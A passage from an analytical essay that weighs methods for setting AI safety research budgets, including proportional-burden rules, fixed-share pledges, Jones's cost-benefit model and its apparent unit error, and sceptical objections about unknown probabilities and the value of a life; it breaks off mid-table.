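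Wang does not conclude that current budgets are better, and concedes that the principle would probably make funding fairer as a starting point for deliberation, provided that the burden data included social causes. Supporters of the principle could adopt this position and reply that a funder may depart from proportional shares but must give a reason. Ordinary differences in cost or promise might explain why a disease gets half its share, but a hundredfold shortfall needs a very good reason.

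The Institute of Medicine took a looser position in 1998. It advised giving burden more weight but also endorsed five criteria that the NIH already used: public health needs, the scientific quality of the research, the potential for scientific progress, a diverse portfolio, and adequate support for infrastructure such as trained people and equipment. Burden is relevant mainly to the first. The list is more realistic than a single formula, but it does not weight the criteria, so officials could use it to defend almost any budget.

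Current burden can also be the wrong measure for research that takes decades. The National Academies note that the burden of Alzheimer's disease is likely to grow, which may justify more early research than its present burden alone would. This is closer to the AI case than the usual comparisons are, because it involves funding research today to prevent harm that is mostly in the future. Unlike forecasts of AI harm, though, forecasts of Alzheimer's can start from millions of existing patients.

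### Military spending as a yardstick

Knight Lee's *a better statement on ai risk*, a draft open letter on LessWrong, applies similar reasoning to AI. Lee asks why the United States spends $800 billion a year on its military but less than $0.1 billion on AI alignment and safety, when superintelligent AI threatens the country as much as all military threats combined. In a later version, *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, Lee argues that a government that spends 8,000 times less on AI alignment than on its military must believe that the risk from AI is 8,000 times smaller.

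Lee assumes that the military risk to a powerful country is below the equivalent of an 8% chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten. The matching risk from AI would then be:

8% ÷ 8,000 = 0.001%

Lee contrasts this with median estimates of 2.1% from superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 5–12% from AI experts. Being fairly confident that the experts are wrong would not justify the current budget. If a politician admits even a 0.05% chance that further study would show the risk to be 2%, that possibility alone adds 0.001 percentage points to the politician's overall estimate of the risk.

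Commenters objected that the ratio between two budgets need not match the ratio between two risks. Lee responds in a footnote by assuming that spending 10% more would reduce both risks by a similar percentage, the same condition that made proportional shares efficient for the lung disease and the blood disorder. Lee adds that if there is an even chance that AI spending works as well as military spending, its expected benefit is at least half as large, and a factor of two hardly matters given an 8,000-fold gap.

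That is a good reply to someone who is only unsure whether the research would work. It is less convincing to the commenter who asked what the money would buy, because we can infer little from the effect of a 10% increase about the effect of a budget hundreds of times larger.

The letter also compares an AI risk on which governments have spent very little with the military risk that remains after spending $800 billion a year. If the armed forces deter attacks, the military risk without them would be higher. Suppose, as an extreme case, that an undefended United States would be certain to suffer the catastrophe. Using the superforecasters' 2.1%, the proportional budget for AI would be:

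2.1% × $800 billion = $17 billion

With Lee's 8%, the figure would be $210 billion. The corrected figure, $17 billion, is much smaller but still about 170 times the current spending in Lee's comparison. The argument therefore depends much more on the assumption about returns than on the exact size of the military risk.

It is also unclear why the military budget should be the benchmark. A University of Oxford press release (2024) compares the US AI Safety Institute's budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) $6.7 billion, which is 670 times as large. The military budget is 80,000 times as large as the institute's. The FDA's work is closer to the institute's than the military's is, but the press release does not estimate how AI risk compares with the risk from unsafe food and drugs, so its comparison cannot show what a proportional budget would be.

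A stricter use of the fair-share principle would add AI to the list of causes of death. If the chance of extinction within 20 years is 1%, the illustrative figure used earlier, the expected toll in the United States is about 170,000 deaths a year. About 3 million Americans die each year from other causes, so AI's share would be roughly 5%, and that share of the NIH's $47 billion budget for 2024 is about $2.5 billion. But few medical researchers know how to keep an AI system under control, so Wang's point about road injuries applies here too. It would be better to calculate AI's share of everything the government spends on research to prevent deaths, from medicine to road safety to defence, but Congress does not set that as a single budget.

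### A third of AI research and development

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Chinese and Western scientists made almost the same request in the Oxford statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS, 2023), and also asked governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

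Bengio, Hinton and colleagues justify the figure by the size of the stakes and a wish for safety funding comparable to capability funding. Neither reason leads to a third in particular. If everything else in the budget counts as capability research, a third for safety leaves twice as much for capabilities. Their estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety shows how large a change they want, but not why it should stop at a third.

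The request resembles the fair-share principle, but capability research is not a competing disease with its own burden. Probably the best defence of setting safety funding as a share of research and development spending is that such spending predicts future burden, which also fits Zhang's complaint. Safety funding would then grow automatically as companies built more powerful systems, and outsiders could check compliance without agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe.

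A fixed ratio does not depend on the size of the risk. A funder who puts the risk at one in ten thousand would spend a third, and so would a funder who puts it at one in two. A company that builds translation software would owe the same share as one trying to build superintelligence. A fixed ratio may still be a sensible political compromise, but it cannot be evidence that current spending is too low for the risk.

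The whole also changes what a percentage demands. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests that AI companies spend at least 25% of all their compute on safety research and at least 70% on serving outside customers. This sounds milder than a third, but it leaves only 5% for capability research. Gan's model starts with a lab that devotes 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. If compute stands in for the research budget and the one-third rule leaves the customers' share alone, the allocations compare as follows:

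| | Safety's share of all compute | Safety's share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's starting point | 5% | 9% |
| One-third rule | 18% | 33% |
| AI Futures Project | 25% | 83% |

A company can also pledge a percentage of the resources it has on a particular date. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to spend, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by then on aligning superintelligent AI. If a company's compute doubled every year, 20% of its original compute would be just over 1% of its total after four years.

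The AI Futures Project suggests phasing in its 25% requirement, starting at about 5%, which is low enough to do little harm if companies effectively spent it all on capabilities. Companies would have to publish the code and results, with limited exceptions, so any capability advances would also benefit their rivals. Regulators would raise the share once the work was producing safety progress without too much capability progress. The share would then depend partly on what the research achieved, which Kitcher's principle sets aside.

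## The view that spending should rise until the next dollar is not worth its cost

Economists say a budget should rise until the next dollar is no longer worth spending. *Health economics and emergence from COVID-19 lockdown* illustrates the idea with a health system that cannot afford all its planned heart and hip operations. Managers can move money to whichever programme would do more good with the next pound, until an extra pound would do equal good in either. They do not have to choose one whole programme over the other.

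Under this view, the size of the burden does not directly affect how much to spend. A disease that kills a million people a year would get no research funding if no research could help them. Mooney, Irwig and Leeder, in *Priority setting in health care*, argue that priorities should depend on marginal cost-effectiveness and equity, not on the size of the burden. Mooney and Wiseman (2000), in *Burden of disease and priority setting*, add that calculating burden wastes the time of scarce analysts, particularly in developing countries.

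*Burden of Illness Estimates for Priority Setting* allows one exception, for research on a problem about which nobody knows anything except its size. It argues that such ignorance is very rare, and that a rough estimate of burden is enough when it occurs. Researchers who measure burden have replied, in *Measuring the Burden of Neglected Tropical Diseases*, that the economists' view has little credibility among policy makers, who want to know what is making people ill. Policy makers' interest is a good reason to collect burden data, but it does not justify allocating a budget in proportion to burden.

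Funders can also use the economists' rule to decide how large the total should be, which proportional shares don't determine. A funder can divide $1 million or $1 trillion in proportion to burden. To find out whether either sum is too small, the funder has to compare what more spending would achieve with what it would cost.

### Jones's condition

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies the rule to extinction. He imagines a typical person with income y, who spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. At the end of the period everyone either dies, with probability δ(x), or lives on. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

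u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming c now, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it because it comes later. At the best level of spending, moving one more dollar from consumption to safety makes no difference:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming a dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life at stake. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c turns this into a formula for s, the share of income that goes to safety:

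s ÷ (1 − s) = elasticity of risk to spending × risk × value of remaining life

The elasticity is the percentage by which extinction risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last term is measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so the rest of a person's life is worth roughly 180 years of consumption.

For a first estimate, Jones takes a risk of 1% and an elasticity of 0.01, so that 1% more spending would lower the risk from 1% to 0.9999%:

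0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

He concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be worthwhile. If the elasticity were zero, the optimal spending would be zero, however large the risk. The elasticity also has to hold at the budget the formula produces, which is far above today's, so evidence about current research would not be enough to establish that it does.

### How spending lowers the risk

Instead of fixing the elasticity, Jones's full model uses a curve that links spending to risk:

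δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−αNx)

The curve has three main parameters. The initial risk, δ₀, is the chance of extinction if nobody spends anything. The removable share, φ, is the fraction of that risk that unlimited spending could eliminate. Effectiveness, α, determines how fast the removable part shrinks as N people each spend x. Jones sets α using ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on the problem.

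His baseline has an initial risk of 1%, half of it removable, and a year's GDP that removes half of the removable part. After the country has spent k years' worth of GDP in total, the risk is:

0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^k

Spending one year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%. No amount of spending lowers it below 0.5%.

Jones assumes that the danger arrives in ten years and that people spend the same share of income on safety every year until then. In his baseline case, the best share is 15.8% of GDP, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is half as large, the best share is 8.3%.

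His 10 million simulations instead drew random values for the initial risk (0 to 2%), the share of that risk that could be removed (0 to 100%), the value of a life ($5 million to $15 million), and the time until the danger (5 to 20 years). The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations.

In 33% of cases, the best amount to spend was zero, because even the first dollar would have bought less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones gives three changes to the baseline that would each be enough to produce this result: cutting the share of the risk that spending can remove to one fifth, cutting the effectiveness of spending to one fifth, or setting the initial risk at 0.1%.

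### An error in the units

The 15.8% cannot be right, because it costs more than the whole risk is worth on Jones's own figures. He puts GDP per person at $85,000 and values the removal of a 1% risk of death at $100,000. His recommended budget would remove only a third of that risk:

Cost: 15.8% × $85,000 × 10 years = $134,000 per person  
Benefit: 0.33% × $10 million = $33,000 per person

The model treats the ten years as a single period, so Jones measures spending as a share of ten years' income. But he enters the value of a life as 180, which is its value in single years of consumption. It should be 18, the value in ten-year periods. Entering 180 has the same effect as valuing each life at $100 million.

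Solving his equation with 180 reproduces his published results. The last column below uses the same equation, with the value of life in the same units as the spending. Both calculations include his adjustments for discounting and for the years people will live before the danger arrives.

| Assumptions | Best share of GDP a year, as published | With matching units |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0 |
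| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| Only 20% of the risk removable | 5.9% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0 |
| Life valued at $15 million | 20.2% | 0 |
| One future generation counted | 29.5% | 4.9% |

A simpler check gives the same answer for the baseline. In slides for a talk in August 2025, Jones summarises the baseline as spending a year's GDP to cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That would cost each American $85,000 and buy safety worth $25,000. The first dollars buy a little more safety than the average dollar, but still only about 40 cents' worth each.

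In a rough recalculation, the correction raises the share of simulations in which the best amount is zero from a third to more than four fifths. If the spending lasts ten years, the correction also cuts the first estimate from 1.8% to 0.18% a year, or about $56 billion for the United States. This figure assumes an elasticity of 0.01, but on Jones's baseline curve a budget of that size has an elasticity of about 0.006. The elasticity falls in proportion to the budget, so cutting the budget never brings the two sides of the formula into balance.

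None of this refutes the condition itself or the claim that large sums could be worth spending. Jones chose an initial risk of 1% to be cautious. With his other baseline values, spending becomes worthwhile once that risk passes about 2.4%, and at 5% the best amount to spend is about 8% of GDP a year. In a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. A reader who accepts those estimates can still reach Jones's conclusion, but one who puts the risk at 1% must be more optimistic about how much research can reduce it.

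His more recent recommendation is much smaller. In Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, slides from a talk in May, he calls it easy to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year. Whether it is easy can be judged from the break-even reduction, which is the smallest cut in the probability of catastrophe that would justify a given sum. At $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3,300 trillion, so for ten years of this spending:

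$1 trillion ÷ $3,300 trillion = 0.03 percentage points

On Jones's baseline curve, spending $1 trillion would lower the risk by only 0.011 percentage points. If the initial risk were 5%, the same spending would lower the risk by 0.055 percentage points and pass the test.

The baseline curve may understate how much the first few billion dollars would reduce the risk. It implies that spending $1 billion would lower a 1% risk to about 0.99999%, and that the next billion would do almost exactly as much. But a new field might have a few cheap, important projects that nobody has funded and many weaker ones. Funders could then have good reason to spend several billion dollars but no reason to spend a trillion. A curve that is nearly straight at low budgets cannot represent this case.

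### The comparison with COVID-19

Jones took the idea for his model from the pandemic. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people stayed home and businesses closed in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so he suggests a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

The comparison shows that a rich country will give up a noticeable part of its income to avoid deaths, even when most people expect to survive. This sacrifice also passes a rough cost-benefit test. A loss of 4% of GDP is $3,400 per person, which at $10 million a life is worth paying to reduce each person's risk of death by 0.034 percentage points. To justify that loss, the restrictions would have had to prevent deaths equal to about a ninth of the 0.3% toll.

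Jones says that the analogy has many limitations, including that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. In an earlier model, he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow found that society would have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid a virus that killed 0.44% of people. He repeated the caution to Gilson, saying the lesson holds whether or not the country spent the right amount.

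The United States gave up 4% of GDP for only about one year in response to a 0.3% risk. At the same rate, a 1% risk would justify giving up 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year if spread over a decade. The comparison is also limited because staying at home reduces infections within weeks, while a research budget may produce nothing for years.

### A planner who can remove the risk entirely

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach even larger figures by asking instead what share of consumption a benevolent planner would give up every year, forever, to guarantee that advanced AI turns out well for people. They suppose that AI can do every economically valuable task better than people and has taken over the main decisions in the economy. Consumption then grows by 5% to 40% a year if the AI's goals match human interests, but humanity dies out, either at once or later,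 if they do not.

For a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance after 50 years, the planner would give up at least 12%, the figure for the slowest growth and a discount rate of 5% a year. The share rises to 25% with growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, and to 98% with the fastest growth and a discount rate of 0.2%. These figures assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling adds the same amount. Growiec and Prettner think people are probably more averse to risk than that, in which case the planner would give up almost everything or would not build the AI at all.

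It is possible to see where the 12% comes from. For an immediate risk p, their equations reduce to the following, where f is the share of consumption given up, g the growth rate and ρ the discount rate:

−ln(1 − f) = p × (ln C₀ + g ÷ ρ)

C₀ is today's consumption divided by the level at which life has no value to the planner. The printed results imply that C₀ is 47,000. If that figure is today's consumption in dollars per person, which seems likely, the threshold is $1 a year, and a life on $2 a year would still have some value. Raising the threshold to $1,000 a year would lower the 12% to about 5%.

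The planner's payment also buys complete safety, so the result is an upper limit on what safety is worth, not a research budget. Unlike Jones's model, this one has no term for how effectively spending reduces risk. Growiec and Prettner call current underinvestment "colossal", which follows only if research can remove a meaningful part of the risk, though that part can be small. If removing the whole risk is worth 12% of consumption, giving up 0.1% is worthwhile if it removes at least about 0.8% of the risk.

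Growiec and Prettner present the 10% figure as holding even for the low estimates of Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who dismisses the danger. But the planner's two 1% risks apply after an AI takeover. To illustrate LeCun's position, they give such AI a 50% chance of arriving and then a 1% chance of taking over, so the probability of a takeover is 0.5%. A planner who held that view today would give up about 0.06% of consumption, or roughly $12 billion a year in the United States. That is still a lot of money for someone who considers the danger remote, but it is about 200 times less than Growiec and Prettner suggest.

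### Ordinary government cost-benefit analysis

Governments already have a procedure for deciding whether a safety measure is worth its cost, and it does not require a model of growth or utility. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply it to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

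The calculation starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. Together they imply a 17% chance of catastrophe over the century, or 1.85% over a decade if the risk is constant. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, each American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

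Shulman and Thornley expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They use the lowest value of a statistical life in the Department of Transportation's range, $7 million:

0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million people = about 181,500 lives  
181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion  
$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion

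The last line discounts the benefit at 7% a year, the highest rate that the White House office overseeing regulation tells agencies to use. It also assumes that the government pays all the costs at the start and gets all the benefits at the end, but the package still passes the cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is a reduction of 0.5 points. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

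The arithmetic is sound, but the reduction of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 such worlds, and call this a low bar. Their figure implies that a dollar reduces risk about 20 times as much as it does at Jones's baseline. This is why they favour spending, while Jones, using a similar value of life and corrected units, would favour spending nothing.

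The listed measures would cost about $320 billion, of which AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion, or $1 billion a year. Most of the rest would go to pandemic prevention, which Shulman and Thornley believe would pay for itself by preventing outbreaks like COVID-19. The package could therefore pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI research achieved nothing, so passing is not evidence that safety research is underfunded.

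The AI part has to be tested separately. Under the same cautious assumptions, reducing the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, so $10 billion of research breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.0015 points, or 1 in 65,000. Someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this decade would need to believe that the research could remove about 1/650 of that risk. That requirement seems modest, and the calculation supports spending on the scale of $1 billion a year much better than it supports $100 billion.

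These calculations count only American lives. If a discovery made in the United States protects everyone, other countries have a reason to share the cost, and measures that would be too expensive for one government may be worthwhile for several. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points is not worth its cost to the United States alone but could be worth it to a group of countries.

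### What future generations add

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, often base their case on this. Jones leaves it out of his main results to show that self-interest is enough, and then adds it as a separate term:

V becomes V + W, where W is the value placed on future people

In his example, W represents a future population the same size as today's. Each future person's life is worth twice the remaining life of a typical American today, because that American is about 40 and has already lived half their life. With this value of W, the best share of GDP to spend rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. In the simulations, the average rises from 8.1% to 18.4%, and the share of simulations in which the best amount is zero falls from 33% to 15%.

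Counting future people makes a bigger difference once the units match. It raises the baseline from no spending to 4.9% of GDP a year, or about $1.5 trillion. This weakens Jones's claim that a purely selfish view is enough to justify spending. At a 1% risk and his assumed effectiveness, the case for spending depends on caring about people who do not yet exist.

Growiec and Prettner's model has no separate term for future generations, but its planner adds up human welfare forever, so later people count unless discounting makes them negligible. With 5% growth, the years after the first 50 make up about 10% of the planner's total at a discount rate of 5%, and about 70% at 1%. The choice of discount rate can therefore give future generations substantial weight even if no one mentions them.

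Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out the loss of all future lives. If that loss is overwhelmingly bad, even a tiny reduction in the risk justifies almost any sacrifice today. A government that acted on this might cut pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies, and voters would remove it from office. Cost-benefit analysis does not lead to such demands because it is based largely on what citizens would pay for their own safety. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to people already alive in 2025. Counting only those people lowers the package's benefit from $646 billion to $517 billion, which is still more than the package would cost.

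They do leave some room for the longtermist view. They think governments should fund projects like refuges, which would help civilisation recover but do little for most people alive today, as far as citizens are willing to pay for them.

### Which inputs anyone has measured

The value of a statistical life is the best-supported number in these estimates. Economists infer it from surveys, from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, or from what people spend on products such as smoke alarms and bicycle helmets. The Department of Transportation's 2021 range was $7 million to $16.5 million, so careful analysts can disagree by a factor of about two. The data come from small risks, often around 1 in 10,000, and sceptics doubt that they apply to everyone dying at once. GDP, consumption and population are also measured, with errors too small to matter here.

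The estimates of the probability of catastrophe (Ord's 10%, the survey medians of 5% and 10%, and Jones's range of 0 to 2%) are all expert opinions, and we cannot use the data behind the value of life to choose between them. Economists have estimated risk aversion from how people save and work, but Growiec and Prettner admit that applying it to the survival of humanity is uncharted territory. How much weight to give future generations is a moral choice.

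Neither Jones nor Gan has data on how much safety spending reduces risk. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and he draws his alternatives from a range of 0 to 99%. He concedes in his slides that the simple calculation from the value of life is incomplete because it ignores effectiveness. Gan's model of a lab's compute assumes that safety research is much more effective. Gan calibrates it to a worked example from the AI Futures Project, in which safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% and customers lose only about two months' worth of the services they would otherwise have received while the most powerful systems were being developed. Jones's baseline requires a year's GDP to remove a similar proportion of the risk.

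The measured inputs are enough to calculate how effective research must be to justify its cost. At $10 million per life, and counting only Americans, $1 billion is worth spending if it lowers the probability of extinction by at least one in 3.3 million. Someone who believes the next $1 billion of safety research would achieve that reduction should call the field underfunded, even if they think extinction is unlikely.

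## The view that such comparisons cannot show underfunding

Sceptics can accept the economists' rule and still doubt that anyone can apply it to AI. Some of their arguments, if sound, show only that nobody can tell whether AI safety research has too little money or too much. Others give a reason to think that the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. The two kinds of argument are easy to confuse, but showing that Jones's calculations are unreliable does not show that the current budget is large enough.

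### Probabilities with no record behind them

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised several doubts about Jones's work in a set of slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2025). He admires the work and thinks economists should not abandon an important problem for lack of data. But he questions the parallel with COVID-19, because the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what a safety budget would pay for. COVID-19 killed identifiable people, and the cost of fighting it was well defined.

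Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for cases where nobody can put reliable numbers on the probabilities. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, contrasts such cases with house fires in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), on the Australian Treasury's website. About 1 house in 300 catches fire each year, so insurers can set premiums and governments can decide how much to spend on firefighters. There is no similar record of how often AI catastrophes happen. If the 1% in Jones's baseline is a guess, then the dollar figure from multiplying it by $10 million is also a guess.

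Shulman and Thornley reply that their estimates need not be accurate, because their conclusion often holds as long as the risk exceeds some low value. This is a good answer to someone unsure whether the risk is 1% or 5%, but it does less to settle how far research would lower the risk, which affects the result just as much.

A very low threshold can also be a weakness. In one scenario from Growiec and Prettner, the planner gives up a substantial share of consumption even though the risk of long-run extinction "would seem to be almost negligible". A sceptic can fairly object that a model that requires large sacrifices at almost any probability would require them for almost any imaginable catastrophe.

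Lashkari suggests another rule for such cases, max-min, which *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) credits to Gilboa and Schmeidler's work of 1989. The planner starts with a set of probabilities that all seem plausible. For each possible budget, the planner finds the worst expected result within that set, and then chooses the budget whose worst result is least bad. With π(a) as the probability of catastrophe under budget a, and Π as the plausible set, the rule is:

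max over a of { min over π in Π of [π(a) × u(catastrophe) + (1 − π(a)) × u(no catastrophe)] }

If the planner is unsure only about the size of the risk, max-min leads to more spending, because the worst case is a high risk. But if the planner is unsure whether research works, the worst case is that the money achieves little, and max-min can lead to no spending. In the table, which applies max-min to Jones's model with matching units, effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove.

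| Plausible initial risk | Plausible effectiveness | Worst case | Best share of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 1% and 50% | 0 |
| 0.5% to 5% | 50% | 5% and 50% | 8% |
| 5% | 20% to 50% | 5% and 20% | 0 |
| 0.5% to 10% | 20% to 50% | 10% and 20% | 7% |

Max-min still requires judgement. Someone has to decide that a 10% risk is plausible and a 50% risk is not, and the budget depends entirely on the highest risk they count as plausible.

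Leigh argues that when the worst outcome is terminal, uncertainty is a reason to give more weight to prevention, since there is no second try. As the third row of the table shows, his argument also requires some confidence that prevention works. He also thinks that giving up cost-benefit analysis would leave us without a disciplined way to weigh the loss. On balance, the lack of a record is a good reason to distrust a figure like 15.8% of GDP and anyone who claims to have proved underfunding. It doesn't support the current budget either, because the odds are unknown at that level of spending too.

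### What a life should cost

In a forum post based on Jones's paper, Impatient_Longtermist (2025) claims that *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), or a factor of more than 1,000. The claim depends on valuing each life at about $10 million. Charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each, so a safety project that only just passed Jones's test would spend about 2,000 times as much per life saved.

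At $5,000 a life, $1 billion of research has to save 200,000 people. A donor can count all 8 billion people whom extinction would kill, so the research must lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 40,000. That is about 80 times the reduction that would justify the same spending for a US government that counted only American lives and valued each at $10 million.

The right standard depends on who is paying. A donor can choose between a malaria charity and an AI safety group, so the comparison is fair for them. Someone who thinks that $1 billion of safety research would lower the risk by one in a million should want the US government to fund it, but should still give their own money to the malaria charity.

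A government that regulates cars or air pollution uses its residents' money to protect those residents. Most of its safety rules would fail if they had to save a life for every $5,000 they cost. Some people may accept that conclusion and want rich countries to send the money abroad, but their argument applies to nearly all domestic safety spending, not just to AI spending. The $5,000 price also would not hold for very large sums. At that price, the $100 billion a year that Jones calls easy to justify would have to prevent 20 million deaths a year, about a third of all deaths in the world.

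The economist Judith Chevalier tests the $10 million against what the United States actually pays to avoid extinction. In *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), she looks at the defence against asteroids, including a 2022 mission that changed the path of a harmless one. She estimates that about $3 billion of spending lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population within ten years by 0.0012 percentage points:

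0.0012% × 340 million people = about 4,100 lives  
$3 billion ÷ 4,100 = about $0.73 million per life

Chevalier rounds this to $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now. Her calculation treats asteroids big enough to destroy one city as if they would kill everyone in the country. Excluding these asteroids raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, still far below Jones's figure.

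Chevalier raises the possibility that people think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. She also suggests that the public may be unable to judge such small probabilities, and so does not press for more spending. In a 2023 poll, only 9% of American adults thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence. In any case, a low budget is poor evidence of how large the budget should be, because if it were good evidence, no field could ever be underfunded. Chevalier herself writes that Jones's core conclusion, that society should invest significantly against the threat, "seems incontrovertible".

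Climate change would give a higher benchmark than asteroids. Lashkari puts current US spending on preventing climate change at 0.6% to 1.2%, apparently of GDP, which would be at least $170 billion a year.

### If the danger lasts for centuries

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that high estimates of risk weaken the longtermist case for AI safety. That case rests mostly on benefits to people not yet born, but unless the danger soon passes, humanity will probably not survive many more centuries even if it survives this one.

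His simplest model gives every century of human existence the same value, v, and the same chance of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is:

v × (1 − r) ÷ r

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999. Suppose that someone halves the risk for this century only. If the risk was 20%, the chance of survival rises by 10 percentage points, and survival brings this century plus an expected four more:

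10% × 5v = 0.5v

If the risk was 2%, the chance of survival rises by only 1 point, but survival brings 50 centuries:

1% × 50v = 0.5v

Halving the risk is worth half a century in both cases. Removing it is worth one century, because humanity still faces the same danger in the next. That is a great deal, but far less than the astronomical value some longtermists claim.

They can avoid this result by assuming that the danger will soon pass. In Thorstad's calculations, if the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the same cut is worth 2.8 centuries, and if it lasts fifty, the cut is worth only 0.1 centuries. Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom, growing wealth or settlements on other planets will make the period short.

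He does not assess the possibility that advanced AI will end it, for example by letting a single authority manage all the other risks. This is a serious gap when the argument is applied to AI safety, because if controllable AI would make later centuries much safer, research that helps humanity survive its arrival could be worth far more than one century.

The argument barely affects estimates that count only people now alive. Most of those people's remaining years fall within this century, so the estimates depend little on whether the danger persists until 2300. A constant risk of 20% per century would shorten an average of 40 remaining years to about 38, which lowers the value of saving a life by about 4%. Thorstad agrees that his models do little to challenge projects whose benefits to living people are enough to justify them.

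Thorstad's argument also doesn't undermine Jones's version with future people, because that version adds only one generation, less than the four centuries that Thorstad's simplest model allows at a risk of 20%. Thorstad therefore removes one reason for calling AI safety underfunded, but he doesn't deny that it is. He accepts that reducing existential risk could be "quite valuable" at current levels of spending.

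### Harms that leave people alive

Some of the catastrophes people fear from AI would not kill anyone. Lashkari lists mass unemployment, the concentration of economic and political power, and the loss of the fulfilment people find in work. Leigh worries that a government or company with superhuman AI could gain such an advantage that competition, politics and diplomacy no longer restrain it.

A count of deaths misses these harms, and DALYs would include only the illness that follows from them. Someone could invent a disability weight for life under a permanent dictatorship, but it would be a moral and political judgement, and people would disagree about it at least as much as they do about the probability. With a weight of 0.25, a person with 40 years left would lose the equivalent of 10 healthy years, and the dictatorship would be a quarter as bad as extinction.

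Leaving out a harm makes the total too low, which would favor spending more, but the total can also be too high if it counts other outcomes as deaths. The survey that Jones cites asked researchers about extinction together with permanent and severe disempowerment, and Ord's 10% covers any event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Shulman and Thornley treat all of Ord's 10% as a chance of at least 5 billion deaths. Putting the survey's lower median of 5% into Jones's model treats all of it as a chance that everyone dies. If only half of that 5% is a chance of extinction, the risk of death is 2.5%, barely above the 2.4% at which spending becomes worthwhile in the corrected model.

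Safety research may also be the wrong remedy for some harms from AI. An AI that perfectly obeys its owner could help a dictator stay in power, and mass unemployment would call for changes in tax and welfare, much as Wang thinks road injuries call for lower speed limits. This objection shows that a comparison based on deaths is incomplete, but not whether a complete one would favour more spending or less.

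### The cost of delay

Making AI safer can also slow its development. Lashkari asks whether anyone can separate spending on safety from the pace of AI development, since most of the proposals for reducing danger that Bengio and others made in a 2024 paper would affect both. If AI would cure diseases, some people will die during a delay, and a cost-benefit test should count those deaths.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models a planner deciding whether to use an AI that would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The decision depends on the planner's risk aversion, which is higher when the value of extra consumption falls faster as people consume more. The table shows the largest extinction risk the planner would accept.

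| Risk aversion | AI raises growth only | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
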